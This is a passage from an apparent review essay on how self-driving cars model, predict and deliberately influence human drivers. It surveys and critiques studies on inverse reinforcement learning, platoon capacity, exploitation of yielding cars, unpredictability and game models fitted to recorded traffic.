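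The robot starts by giving each weight a probability of 25%. It typically ends up giving the true weight a probability of 50% for the driver who plans three steps ahead, 44% for five steps and 25% for seven (converted from the paper's average log loss). It therefore learns almost nothing from the driver who plans seven steps ahead.

In randomly generated decision problems, every bias tested could make the reward easier to infer except one based on prospect theory. That bias, which changed how people valued gains and losses, is the closest of them to the risk-aware model of Kwon and colleagues, although it left out the weighting of probabilities. So there is little reason to expect the rewards of people who misjudge risk to be easier to infer.

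The robot in the driving simulation had exact information about how far ahead the driver planned. A real car would have to infer this from the same few seconds of driving that it uses to infer what the driver wants. Chan and colleagues describe their work as an analysis, not a practical algorithm.

### Paying for a better model only when it matters

Detailed driver models also take computing time, which a car has to find several times a second. Much of the time it doesn't need them, because a driver cruising in the next lane will probably keep cruising. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* proposes that the car use a costly model only while it is likely to improve the car's driving enough. The researchers gave a simulated car three models:

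| Model of the driver | Relative planning time |
|---|---|
| Keeps his heading and speed | 1 |
| Makes his own best plan, assuming the car keeps its speed | About 2 |
| Gives the best response to the car's plan | About 4 |

The car switches to a more costly model when

estimated gain in reward > λ × extra computing time

where λ is the price of computing time. If λ is 0.1 points per unit in the table, switching from the cheapest model to the most costly one adds 3 units, so it has to gain the car more than 0.3 points.

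To estimate what it would gain from a model that needs more computation, the car treats the driver's latest real action as what a perfect model would have predicted. It then estimates how that prediction would have changed its own next action, and how much reward the change would have added. Making a full plan with the larger model would use the computation the car is trying to avoid. If the estimated gain is large enough, the car switches straight to the best model, since there may be no time to try the one in between. It switches back down one model at a time.

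The researchers tested this in three scenarios, with 30 starting positions in each, and report average rewards and computation times only in graphs. In the first scenario, traffic cones narrowed the road so that either the car or the driver had to yield. The model that needed the least computation often failed to predict who would go first. Switching between it and the model that needed the next least earned nearly as much reward as always using the better of the two, while taking closer to the first model's computation time.

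In the second scenario, the car tried to merge into a gap that was too small unless the driver behind it made room. Only the best-response model predicted that he would, and the switching car used that model only for the merge. With a lower λ, it switched sooner and merged faster.

The switching car did less well in the third scenario, where a driver wanted to enter the car's lane and the car had to make space for him. It earned more reward than with either low-compute model alone, but let him in later than a car that always used the best-response model. The car estimates its gain only one step ahead, while the benefit of making space comes several steps later.

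The researchers also had to set λ separately for each scenario, at values from 0.01 to 5, partly because the rewards had different scales. A car on the road would need one rule that works everywhere. The researchers tested the method only with simulated drivers, and let the car switch models for only one driver at a time.

None of the three models includes misjudged risk, varying levels of reasoning or missed objects. An engineer could add a model that does, but the method assumes that models needing more computation give better results on average, and a complicated model of the wrong bias may not. The car also uses the driver's most recent actions to decide whether to switch to a more computationally demanding model. A driver who hasn't noticed the car may keep driving exactly as the least demanding model predicts until he needs to brake.

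## Influencing many drivers and meeting the same driver again

In the earlier experiments, an automated car influenced one driver for a few seconds. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) proposes using many such cars to rearrange traffic so that more vehicles fit on a road.

### How the order of cars sets a lane's capacity

Automated cars can coordinate with each other and so drive close together in a line, which engineers call a platoon. In the model of Lazar and colleagues, an automated car leaves a short gap s behind another automated car and a longer gap h behind a human-driven one. A human driver leaves the longer gap behind everyone. If vehicles have length L and a share α of those in the lane are automated, the average stretch of road per vehicle is

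random order: L + α² × s + (1 − α²) × h

one platoon: L + α × s + (1 − α) × h

The square appears because a short gap needs two automated cars in a row, which in random order happens with probability α × α. With the paper's example of 4-metre vehicles and gaps of 11 and 30 metres, the lane holds:

| Traffic in the lane | Road per vehicle | Vehicles per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 34 m | 29 |
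| Half automated, random order | 29.25 m | 34 |
| Half automated, one platoon | 24.5 m | 41 |

Sorting the cars therefore adds about 19%. Lazar and colleagues prove that with these distances the gain never exceeds about 20%, whatever the share of automated cars. For any distances, it can't exceed a factor of two.

On a road with several lanes, spreading the automated cars evenly across the lanes is the worst arrangement. The best arrangement mixes automated and human-driven cars in at most one lane. Most of the benefit comes from choosing the lanes well. Using the same distances in the paper's formula, sorting the cars within the mixed lane then adds at most 9% on a two-lane road and 6% on a three-lane road.

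The researchers add that 20% more capacity could halve the delay from congestion, because delay grows with the fourth power of traffic in a standard formula. The effect on a whole trip depends on how full the road is. By that formula, a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road takes 23 minutes when traffic equals the road's practical capacity, and the extra capacity cuts this to 21.4 minutes. With twice as much traffic, the extra capacity cuts the trip from 68 minutes to 43.

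### One driver for each automated car

Human drivers are in the way of the best arrangement, so the automated cars have to move them. The leader-follower planner needs too much computation to predict many drivers at once. Each automated car therefore considers its effect on a single human driver, with whom it is "paired", and treats everyone else's movements as fixed. The plan has three phases:

1. The automated cars move to their assigned lanes. If a gap is too small, the car pairs with the driver behind it and counts on him to slow down.
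2. If the plan reserves a lane for automated cars, they clear it of human drivers. An automated car with a human driver behind it slows down so that he moves to the lane on the right.
3. In the remaining mixed lane, automated cars form a platoon, either by leading drivers out of the way or by swapping places with cars from the reserved lane.

Lazar and colleagues simulated 20 vehicles on a two-lane road with different shares of automated cars. The resulting road capacity was between the capacities for no influence and for perfect order. It was close to perfect order when few cars were automated, and close to no influence when many were, because each automated car planned alone and considered only one other vehicle. The paper shows the gains in a graph and gives no average.

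The human drivers in these simulations were programs that maximised the reward from the 2016 planner. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that real people differ and that this could greatly affect the results. A driver stuck behind a slowing car might tailgate it or pass on the other side.

The capacity formula also assumes that people keep the same gap whatever vehicles are around them. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study that varied the share of automated trucks from 20% to 80%, suggests that they don't. In the example with half the cars automated, the gain from sorting would disappear if human drivers near platoons left gaps of 39.5 metres instead of 30.

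The car's objective is now traffic flow, which neither its passenger nor the driver it influences has chosen. The passenger wants to arrive, but her car slows down to make another driver leave the lane, and he loses his place without knowing why. Both may gain if traffic moves faster, but so may everyone else on the road, including people who gave up nothing. In an assistance game, the car would slow down like this only if its passenger cared enough about other people's delays.

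Sadigh describes another way to reduce congestion, a pricing scheme that leaves the passenger a choice. Customers of an automated ride service choose between routes with different prices and delays, while human drivers take the quickest route. A customer on the slower route knows the delay she accepted and the price she got in return. In related traffic simulations, when automated cars were set to accept longer routes, average travel time was a quarter of that in the worst selfish outcome.

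### Drivers who learn what the car will do

The capacity plan and the planner behind it assume that a driver will respond to a manoeuvre the same way every time. Human drivers rarely meet the same stranger twice, but cars in a fleet may all run the same software, so a person who has met one of them has learned something about how the others behave.

Suppose the driver beside the gap thinks an automated car is equally likely to be pushy or timid. If he doesn't brake, a pushy car merges 70% of the time and a timid one never does. He therefore expects a merge with probability 35% if he holds his speed, which loses him 3.5 points on average. Braking loses him 2, so he brakes. One day he reacts slowly and the car backs off. He lowers his estimate of the probability that such cars are pushy from 50% to 23%, and of the chance of a merge to 16%. Holding his speed now loses him only 1.6 points on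 average, so he stops braking for them.

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether people adapt in this way. Their car used the leader-follower planner and tried to slow the other driver down. Each participant met it 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout, and earned points for making progress without crashing. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

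Online participants passed the automated car more often in their last encounters than in their first (p < 0.001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start. The ten drivers in the simulator also got further along the road by the end, in all three settings. They had practised beforehand without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so getting better at using the simulator probably doesn't explain the result.

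Participants had a good reason to resist, though, because they earned points for going faster. The researchers suggest that a car might be designed to slow down speeding drivers, but they rewarded their car for any reduction in the driver's speed. People might adapt less to a car that merges once and then gets out of the way.

### Keeping drivers guessing

Sagheb and colleagues propose to make the car harder to predict. They tried three changes to the planner:

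- adding random noise to the car's actions, within safety limits;
- rewarding the car for driving differently from before;
- rewarding it for keeping the driver unsure whether it wants to avoid a collision.

In the merge example, the last method is meant to keep the driver's estimated probability of a merge above 20%, so that braking remains his better choice. In tests on five types of simulated driver, it slowed every type more than the original planner or random noise did.

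They then tested it on 11 people who carried blocks across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. The original drone always backed off when a person came within a certain distance. The unpredictable one switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer one, and spent significantly less time backing off over 25 crossings. The participants seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the original drone, but the difference between early and late crossings was not significant (p = 0.09), so the study is weaker evidence that people adapt.

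In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) give the car a model of how a driver adapts to it. In this model, the driver has a current strategy, such as driving defensively, and a rule for how that strategy changes in response to the car's behaviour. The car is uncertain about both and learns about them as it drives.

Twenty people encountered this new car, the original car and the noisy car 30 times each on a highway and 30 times each at an intersection. All three cars slowed people down at first, but by the end only the new one still did. At the intersection, the new car also had fewer collisions than the other two, while on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Participants found the new car harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. The people it influenced also scored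 fewer points, because the car did well by slowing them down.

### Do people exploit cars that yield?

Engineers could avoid influencing people by building a car that always gives way, but then drivers and pedestrians may learn to take advantage of it. In the merge example, a driver who is certain the car will back off has no reason to brake, so he never lets it in. Millard-Ball made a similar argument in 2018, predicting that people would widely exploit such cars.

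*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) models a pedestrian and a vehicle that approach a crossing point and repeatedly choose to go fast or slow. Each loses time by yielding, and both lose much more if neither yields. In a one-turn version, a player who yields loses 1 second, and a collision is as bad as losing U seconds. At the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each refuses to yield with probability 1/U. If U is 100, each refuses 1% of the time, and both refuse in one of 10,000 encounters on average. The small chance that the car won't yield gives the pedestrian a reason to yield sometimes.

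The threat works only if the car would occasionally carry it out. Soni and Fox suggest that the car may not need to collide with anyone, because people also dislike a vehicle coming too close.

They tested the game with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, each of whom crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, a person on board could stop it, and participants had to walk in small steps. People became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. The best fit gave U a value of only 3 seconds, probably because nobody expected to be hurt. Three emergency stops occurred when participants deliberately tested the person on board. These participants said they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This is weak evidence that people act more aggressively when they know a vehicle will stop, because the study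 had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recorded traffic to compare 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a car operated by Waymo, an automated taxi company, with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver nearby.

| Gap when cutting in | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
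|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers typically accepted a smaller gap in front of the Waymo, but the smallest gaps were more common in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they know will let them in, or may correctly judge that it brakes reliably. They also acknowledge that Waymo cars leave more room ahead, which may affect where people cut in.

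Another explanation is that the drivers who cut in front of the Waymo were going faster relative to it, by a median of 6.9 km/h, compared with 3.8 km/h for those who cut in front of human-driven cars. A driver who is pulling away can safely accept a smaller gap, and the comparison at similar speeds doesn't rule this out because it matched only the speed of the car behind. However, the paper's speed figures need checking, because elsewhere it describes the Waymo as at least as fast as the other car in most cases. The recordings also can't show whether anyone learned to cut in, because they don't follow the same drivers over time.

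Simulator evidence supports this in some situations. In one scenario of *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, drivers accelerated earlier when the automated car always yielded than when it didn't. In another, they behaved much the same whether the car always yielded or responded to them. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* provides an anecdote from real roads.

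Designing a car never to give way would not solve the problem. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports on tests of the open-source driving software Autoware in a roundabout. Autoware had the right of way and reacted to an aggressive vehicle only once that vehicle had entered its path, which led to several crashes.

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead have the car yield by default but punish drivers who take advantage of it. Suppose a driver gains 2 points by refusing to let the car in. The car can later hold him up briefly, so that he loses 3 points and the car loses 1, or for twice as long, which doubles both losses. It chooses the shorter delay because that is enough to leave him worse off than if he had let the car in. In an experiment with a virtual car,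 this policy discouraged human drivers from bullying it. On a real road, each punishment would also delay the car's passenger, and the car could punish someone who had not seen it.

### The dispute over deliberate influence

Sadigh argues that drivers already influence each other in many everyday manoeuvres, such as merging. A car that plans for these effects can be more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. Sagheb and colleagues add that even a car that always yields influences people, because it may teach them to drive aggressively around it. If so, engineers can't prevent their car from influencing people and can choose only how it does.

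The evidence for efficiency is mostly theoretical or simulated, and the possible gain in road capacity is modest with realistic distances. The evidence for safety is mixed. Sadigh's car backed off when it estimated that a driver was distracted, and the 2025 car had fewer collisions at the intersection, but not clearly on the highway. The Autoware crashes support predicting other drivers' actions, which a car can do without trying to change them.

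The opposing charge is that deliberate influence uses people as means to someone else's ends. It draws on Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Relying on another driver can't be wrong in itself, since everyone who merges into dense traffic relies on somebody to brake. The charge is stronger when the other driver could not agree to the manoeuvre if he understood it.

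By that test, an ordinary merge is fairly easy to defend. The driver can see that the car is trying to merge, he can often refuse, and he will need the same favour another day. The capacity plan is harder to defend because the driver can see that the car is slow but not why. Traffic lights also make people wait to improve traffic flow, but public authorities install them and everyone knows what they are for.

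The car that hides its intentions does worst, because its method depends on the driver not understanding it. It also takes the opposite approach to work on showing passengers what their car is trying to do. Participants' resistance in the repeated drives is weak evidence that they objected to being influenced, since the experiment rewarded them for getting past the car.

*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) collects experts' views that lend some support to both sides. The experts wanted courteous, non-threatening driving and transparent communication, but they also wanted cars not to disrupt traffic by being too cautious.

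A courtesy term could limit how much any one driver loses, but it would not cover effects on people who never meet the car. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado et al. (2023) point out that drivers often take turns giving way by tacit agreement, and warn that automation could weaken such habits. A driver who has learned to push past automated cars may be less willing to let another person in.

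## Testing driver models on recorded traffic

Most of the planners described so far were tested against simulated drivers built on the planner's own model, or with a few dozen people in a simulator. Recorded traffic is a harder test because its drivers were making real trips and nobody had given them an objective to maximize. Schwarting and colleagues reported a 25% fall in squared prediction error on such recordings. Three papers from 2026 go further by testing whether game models fitted to recordings describe how drivers interact.

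### Rewards from a minute of driving

In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Lv and Wu (2020) learned rewards from a 15-minute NGSIM recording of about 640 metres of US Highway 101. For each five-second stretch of a vehicle's drive, they generated paths the driver could have taken, with different target speeds and lanes. They then looked for reward weights that made the driver's actual path probable under the noisily rational formula. The features covered speed, comfort, risk in front and behind, and how much the driver slowed other vehicles.

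The prediction error was the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the closest of the model's three most probable paths. It averaged 1.75 metres when each driver had separate weights, 2.31 metres when all drivers shared one set, and 3.60 metres for standard rules for following other cars and changing lanes.

The advantage of personal weights is probably overstated. Each driver was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut 50 five-second stretches out of that time, so the stretches must overlap. Even the stretches kept for testing therefore included driving that was also used in training. The shared weights had a cleaner test, with an error of 2.33 metres on drivers whose data was not used in training.

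In this method only one driver optimises, while the surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths or a formula. Some researchers have since fitted the rewards inside a game, so that every driver optimises and anticipates the others. Other researchers have trained simulated drivers on large driving datasets. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these simulated drivers as realistic on public benchmarks. But the simulated drivers' parameters have no behavioural meaning, so an engineer can't compare them across drivers or set them to reach a safety target.

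### Predicting who will cut in

Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, combined learned rewards with a game to predict cut-ins on German motorways. The data came from highD, a collection of vehicle paths recorded by drone. Song selected situations in which the following held for at least one second:

- the gap in the next lane, between the vehicle that would be cut off and the one ahead of it, was 1.0 to 4.5 seconds long;
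- the driver's speed differed from that of the vehicle he would cut off by 0.9 to 8.9 metres per second;
- the driver was behind the vehicle at the front of the gap, and at most 2.4 metres behind the one he would cut off.

Song labelled such a situation a "cut-in" if the driver changed lanes within three seconds of its end, and a "stay" otherwise. These rules are looser than the usual meaning of "cut-in". At 108 km/h, a gap of 4.5 seconds is 135 metres, and the vehicle behind did not have to brake for the lane change to count. The sample therefore probably includes many ordinary lane changes.

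About 21.5% of the 880,000 samples were cut-ins, and Song used 70% of the samples for training. All five models are games in which one driver chooses whether to cut in, the other chooses whether to yield, and both are noisily rational. The benchmark, from a 2022 paper, calculates each driver's reward from the acceleration the driver could expect and the braking needed to avoid a crash. Song's own models learn the weights from the data.

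| Model | All predictions that were right | Predicted cut-ins that happened | Actual cut-ins predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with physics-based rewards | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| Learned, basic features | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| Learned, with warning flags and combined features | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Learned, with recent history added | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Learned, with a short simulation of what comes next | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

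A program that always predicted "stay" would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of these models. Song reasonably replies that the models were tuned to find cut-ins even if that meant more false alarms, and that a car needs this more than overall accuracy. When the best learned model predicted a cut-in, it was right about half the time, compared with 21.5% for guessing.

However, the comparison with the benchmark is doubtful. Out of 1,000 samples, 215 would be cut-ins, and the benchmark, which finds 39% of them, would find 84. If only 4.4% of its predicted cut-ins happened, it must have predicted about 1,900, more than the number of samples. The last row of the table has the same problem. Song's main claim, that learned rewards made predictions over 11 times more precise, depends on the benchmark's impossible 4.4% figure.

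The study also says little about games. To decide whether to cut in, a driver in the game should weigh what happens if the other yields against what happens if he doesn't. In three of the four learned models, Song gives cutting in the same value U in both cases. With p as the probability that the other driver yields, the expected value is then

p × U + (1 − p) × U = U

so p has no effect on the prediction. These models are ordinary predictors of one driver's choice, and their results can't tell us whether drivers anticipate each other's replies.

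Song's fitting procedure limited each learned weight to between −2 and 2, and three of the four weights Song reports for the basic model are exactly 2. Those three values reflect the limit and don't measure how much drivers care, though Song interprets the learned weights as drivers' priorities, such as a strong concern for safety.

Song attributes the failure of the simulation-based model to features that were too noisy or uninformative. Song also notes that the data cover only German motorways and that the models use only data on how vehicles move, not whether a driver is tired or distracted. In a thesis that applies behavioural game theory to traffic recordings, Sarkar reports the more general problem that people rarely choose the action a computational model ranks best.

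### A game fitted to four intersections

Khakpour and colleagues kept the part that drops out of Song's models. They used an existing dataset of evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., three of them with traffic lights. Each case followed one vehicle through an intersection, usually from three seconds before it entered to two seconds after it left. The other players were up to five vehicles that stayed in view throughout, moved at least two metres and came within 35 metres of the first vehicle's path. This gave 370 cases with 819 vehicles for fitting and 42 cases with 96 vehicles for testing.

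Each driver's cost function has terms for speed, lane position, smoothness, the gap to the vehicle ahead and predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. The researchers estimated ten parameters for every driver, including the driver's delay in perceiving what others do. They then solved for a Nash equilibrium in feedback strategies by adapting the method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. They describe the equilibrium as a way to compute how a conflict ends, not as a claim that drivers solve games.

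They compared the game with four alternatives:

- an independent version, in which each driver plans around fixed predictions of the others, as an obstacle planner does;
- a cooperative version, in which all drivers minimise their total cost, like perfect collaborators;
- a model with one reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning, which expects the other vehicles to keep their speed;
- SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with fixed rules for following and giving way.

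The independent and cooperative versions use the same cost terms and solver as the game, and the researchers fitted each separately. Any difference in accuracy should therefore come from how the drivers take each other into account.

A new driver's parameters are unknown, so every model used averages or a shared reward learned from other drivers. The table gives the average position error in metres when the models had only each vehicle's starting position and route. The researchers repeatedly held out a tenth of the 370 cases and predicted them from the rest.

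| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with another vehicle to deal with | 298 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| One learned reward | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game beat the independent version by 0.47 metres for vehicles that were interacting with others, but by only 0.07 metres for the rest, as expected if drivers anticipate each other. It also beat the cooperative version, which suggests that drivers put their own interests first. These results are the best evidence so far from outside a simulator against both the obstacle model and the fully shared reward. But the improvement is only about 6%, and the researchers did not test a leader-follower game.

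The game also had the lowest error on the separate test set of 96 vehicles, at 7.42 metres. When the models were also given each vehicle's destination, their errors fell to between 4.09 and 4.41 metres and no longer differed significantly. The destination apparently determines most of what the game would otherwise have to predict.

The error of over seven metres builds up over about eight seconds. Three seconds ahead, the game's predicted position was off by 2.45 metres on average. About 90% of the squared error lies along the vehicle's path, so the errors are mostly in timing, partly because the recordings don't show when the traffic lights changed.

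The driver's delay in perceiving others is harder to use. Its median estimate was 1.31 seconds, and including it made the fitted paths more accurate. But drivers vary so much that using an average delay made predictions for new drivers worse, so the researchers set the delay to zero for the tests. Solving the game also took 1.9 seconds with two vehicles and 10.4 seconds with four, which is acceptable in a simulator but too slow for a planner in a car, which has to replan several times a second.

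### The log holds only one history

A planner needs to know how a driver would react to each move the car might make, but a recording shows only how the driver reacted to the move the other vehicle actually made.

In the merge example, attentive drivers brake for a merging car 90% of the time and distracted drivers 20% of the time, but both behave alike while the car stays in its lane. If a recording contains only cars that waited, a model that classifies every driver as attentive will predict it as well as one that classifies every driver as distracted, so no score on that recording can show which model is right. The difference still matters, because a car using the first model would merge and a car using the second would wait.

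Recordings that include merges are of limited help because people choose when to merge. If half of all drivers are attentive, but people merge only in front of those who look attentive, the recording will show 90% of drivers braking. A car that applied this figure to all drivers would merge in front of anyone, and only 55% would brake. The car would predict a gain of 2.5 points per merge but would lose an average of 6.25.

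Khakpour and colleagues found the problem in their own model. The cost of a predicted conflict depends on how close the two vehicles will come, and it shrinks quickly with distance d:

exp(−d² / (2 × 3²))

This factor is 0.61 at three metres but 0.01 at nine metres. The median predicted distance in the recordings was 9 to 13 metres, so the term was almost never active. For 71% of the vehicles with crossing traffic, varying the weight on conflicts over its whole range did not appreciably change the fit. The game reproduced the recorded paths to within a metre on average, but the independent and cooperative versions did almost as well, with average errors of 1.03 and 1.05 metres.

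To see what the weight does when it matters, the researchers took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifted one of each pair in time, so that the two would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. They let the game drive both vehicles in 93 such scenarios:

| Weight on conflicts | Scenarios ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 316 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 1,000, with smoother steering and a stronger barrier against contact | 0% |

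Real drivers don't collide in 43% of close encounters, so a model that follows the recorded paths closely can still be badly wrong about encounters tighter than the recorded ones. The researchers recommend setting such weights from safety and comfort targets instead of from data. This makes the simulator usable and even slightly improved its accuracy on the recordings. But it also means the simulated drivers avoid crashes because engineers decided they should. If a self-driving car learned to merge among them, its expectation that people will make room would come from that decision and not from anything real drivers did.

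The method of Huang and colleagues has the same problem during learning. Scoring a lane change that a driver didn't make requires predicting what the vehicle behind would have done. If that vehicle just replays its recorded path, it may drive into the back of the car that has moved in front of it, and the algorithm will wrongly treat the lane change as impossible. The researchers therefore used a car-following formula to control the vehicle behind whenever the gap became too small.

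Replaying the recorded paths gave a better fit in training than simulating reactions with the formula, with an error of 1.90 metres against 1.95. On new drivers it did worse, at 2.39 metres against 2.33. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model shouldn't be judged by how well it fits the log. However, nobody observed whether a real driver would have reacted as the formula predicted.

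A simulator study can test how the same person responds to both moves from the same starting position, whereas a log records only the response to the move that was made. The artificial experiments in the earlier sections therefore provide evidence that recorded traffic cannot, even though their participants risked nothing.

### Who changes speed first

A game must also specify whether one driver leads or both choose at once. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these structures in six public datasets by measuring when each vehicle changed its speed. They did not fit rewards or make predictions.

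They first selected pairs of vehicles in which one was following the other, the two were merging, or their paths crossed. At least one vehicle in each pair had to deviate from a constant speed clearly more than it usually did, and merging or crossing vehicles had to reach the shared stretch of road within a second of each other. This left 11,879 events, most lasting 2 to 3.5 seconds.

For Li and colleagues, a change of speed began when a vehicle's speed differed from the one expected for the road layout by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They called an event concurrent if all the changes fell within 0.4 seconds, and sequential if one vehicle clearly changed speed before the other. In most of the remaining events, only one vehicle changed its speed.

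| Dataset | Merges, concurrent | Merges, sequential | Crossings, concurrent | Crossings, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 58.7% | 37.3% | 44.0% | 48.6% |
| highD (motorways) | 44.4% | 47.6% | none | none |
| inD (intersections) | 54.3% | 44.7% | 46.2% | 50.4% |
| rounD (roundabouts) | 50.8% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Waymo | 52.5% | 41.1% | 52.3% | 40.6% |
| nuPlan | 57.5% | 33.7% | 55.4% | 34.1% |

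In merges, drivers more often changed speed together, except in highD, where there were only 63 merges and the difference was two events. Crossings at roundabouts were more often sequential, probably because drivers entering a roundabout have to give way. At other crossings, the results differed between datasets. When one vehicle followed another, the two patterns were about equally common.

The order also stayed stable in at least 80% of sequential events, which Li and colleagues take as support for leader-follower models. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they called an order stable unless it reversed at least twice, and a typical event hardly lasts long enough for two reversals.

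They also report that one vehicle responded to the other in only about 41% of the pairs they could assess, and conclude that moving first does not always bring about a response. But they had excluded the pairs in which no response followed, and in the other 59% the second vehicle had changed its speed beforehand. The figure therefore can't show how often drivers ignore another vehicle's move.

About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, so some "concurrent" events may be one driver acting first and the other responding quickly. Drivers also show their intentions by steering and indicating, which the method doesn't count. If a driver drifts towards the line before either vehicle changes speed, that driver has acted first, but the method may still count the event as concurrent.

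The vehicle that changes speed first is not necessarily the leader. In the merge example, a driver determined to hold his speed has committed without any visible change, so the merging car that slows down in response appears to have moved first. Li and colleagues caution that their evidence concerns only the timing of drivers' visible actions, not their goals, their information or whether they reach an equilibrium.

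Still, the results are evidence against building the same order of moves into every encounter. For merges, a game without a fixed leader looks like the better default, although at least a third of merges in every dataset were sequential. For roundabouts, the evidence supports a leader-follower game. For urban intersections, the Washington study supports a game between self-interested drivers over either alternative it tested, but the timing data don't settle whether one driver should lead. For motorway cut-ins, Song's results can't support one game over another, because the predictions leave out the other driver's response.

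The 2016 leader-follower planner always treats the automated car as the leader, and nothing in these recordings supports that. A car would do better to infer who leads from the other driver's behavior, much as Tian and colleagues infer how many steps ahead the other driver reasons.

### Driving behind an automated car

Song and Khakpour's team studied people dealing with other human drivers. Li and colleagues included Waymo's recordings but did not separately report encounters with Waymo's own cars. If people treat automated cars differently, a car that relies on a reward learned from ordinary traffic may mispredict the drivers around it.

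*Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* (Wen, Jian and He, 2023) compared 264 cases of a person driving behind a Waymo car with 1,376 cases of a person driving behind another human driver, all from Waymo's public data. Each case lasted at least 15 seconds on a straight stretch of highway, with no lane changes and less than 85 metres between the vehicles.

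They sorted the drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups and fitted a standard car-following formula to each drive. In both groups, maximum acceleration and preferred time gap differed significantly depending on who was in front. But they ran ten such tests, and only the difference in the aggressive drivers' time gap (p = 0.003) would clearly remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

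The grouping also affects what the averages seem to show. Over all drivers, the average gap was about 2.5 seconds behind both Waymo cars and human drivers. Within each group, people seem to leave the Waymo car more room. Aggressive drivers stayed 2.24 seconds behind a Waymo car and 1.98 seconds behind a human, and non-aggressive ones 2.75 and 2.69 seconds. But the researchers sorted the two sets of drivers separately, and 56% of those behind a Waymo car were in the aggressive group, compared with 29% of those behind a human.

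Wen and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to train a neural network that estimates the followers' rewards from speed, distance and the difference in speed. The resulting model reproduced the distances behind Waymo cars more accurately than the car-following formula, with a normalised error of 0.20 compared with 0.27 for non-aggressive drivers, and 0.21 compared with 0.26 for aggressive ones. They report that the recovered preferences differ from those of people following human drivers. For example, non-aggressive drivers at 12 to 16 metres per second preferred to go slower than the Waymo car ahead.

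This doesn't show that people react to the automation itself. A Waymo car may brake and accelerate differently from a human driver, and a driver behind it might adjust to that in the same way without knowing the car was automated. The reason may not matter for prediction while the car's software stays the same, but if an update changes how the car brakes, a reward learned from drivers who followed it before the update could be wrong again.

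Following is also the simplest interaction on the road, since the driver behind can adapt to the car ahead but can hardly compete with it for space. For cut-ins, the comparison by Alhuraish and colleagues found smaller typical gaps in front of Waymo cars, but it did not recover the drivers' rewards. To learn whether drivers let an automated car merge as readily as a human driver, an engineer would need recordings of both merging into similar gaps at similar speeds.

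## Learned objectives in cars on public roads

The robotaxi developer Motional has driven a car through Las Vegas traffic using a reward learned from recorded human driving. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes the planner, DriveIRL, as the first to use inverse reinforcement learning in dense city traffic.

### What Motional learned and what it wrote by hand

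DriveIRL plans in three steps, and only the last one is learned:

1. A generator proposes 50 to 150 paths along the car's route, ranging from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s².
2. A safety filter removes the paths that could lead to a collision.
3. A neural network scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one.

The network combines six kinds of features that the engineers chose, including time to collision, distance to the vehicle ahead and sudden changes in acceleration. Training adjusts the network's parameters, about 88,700 in all, so that the noisily rational formula assigns a high probability to the path closest to what a skilled driver did.

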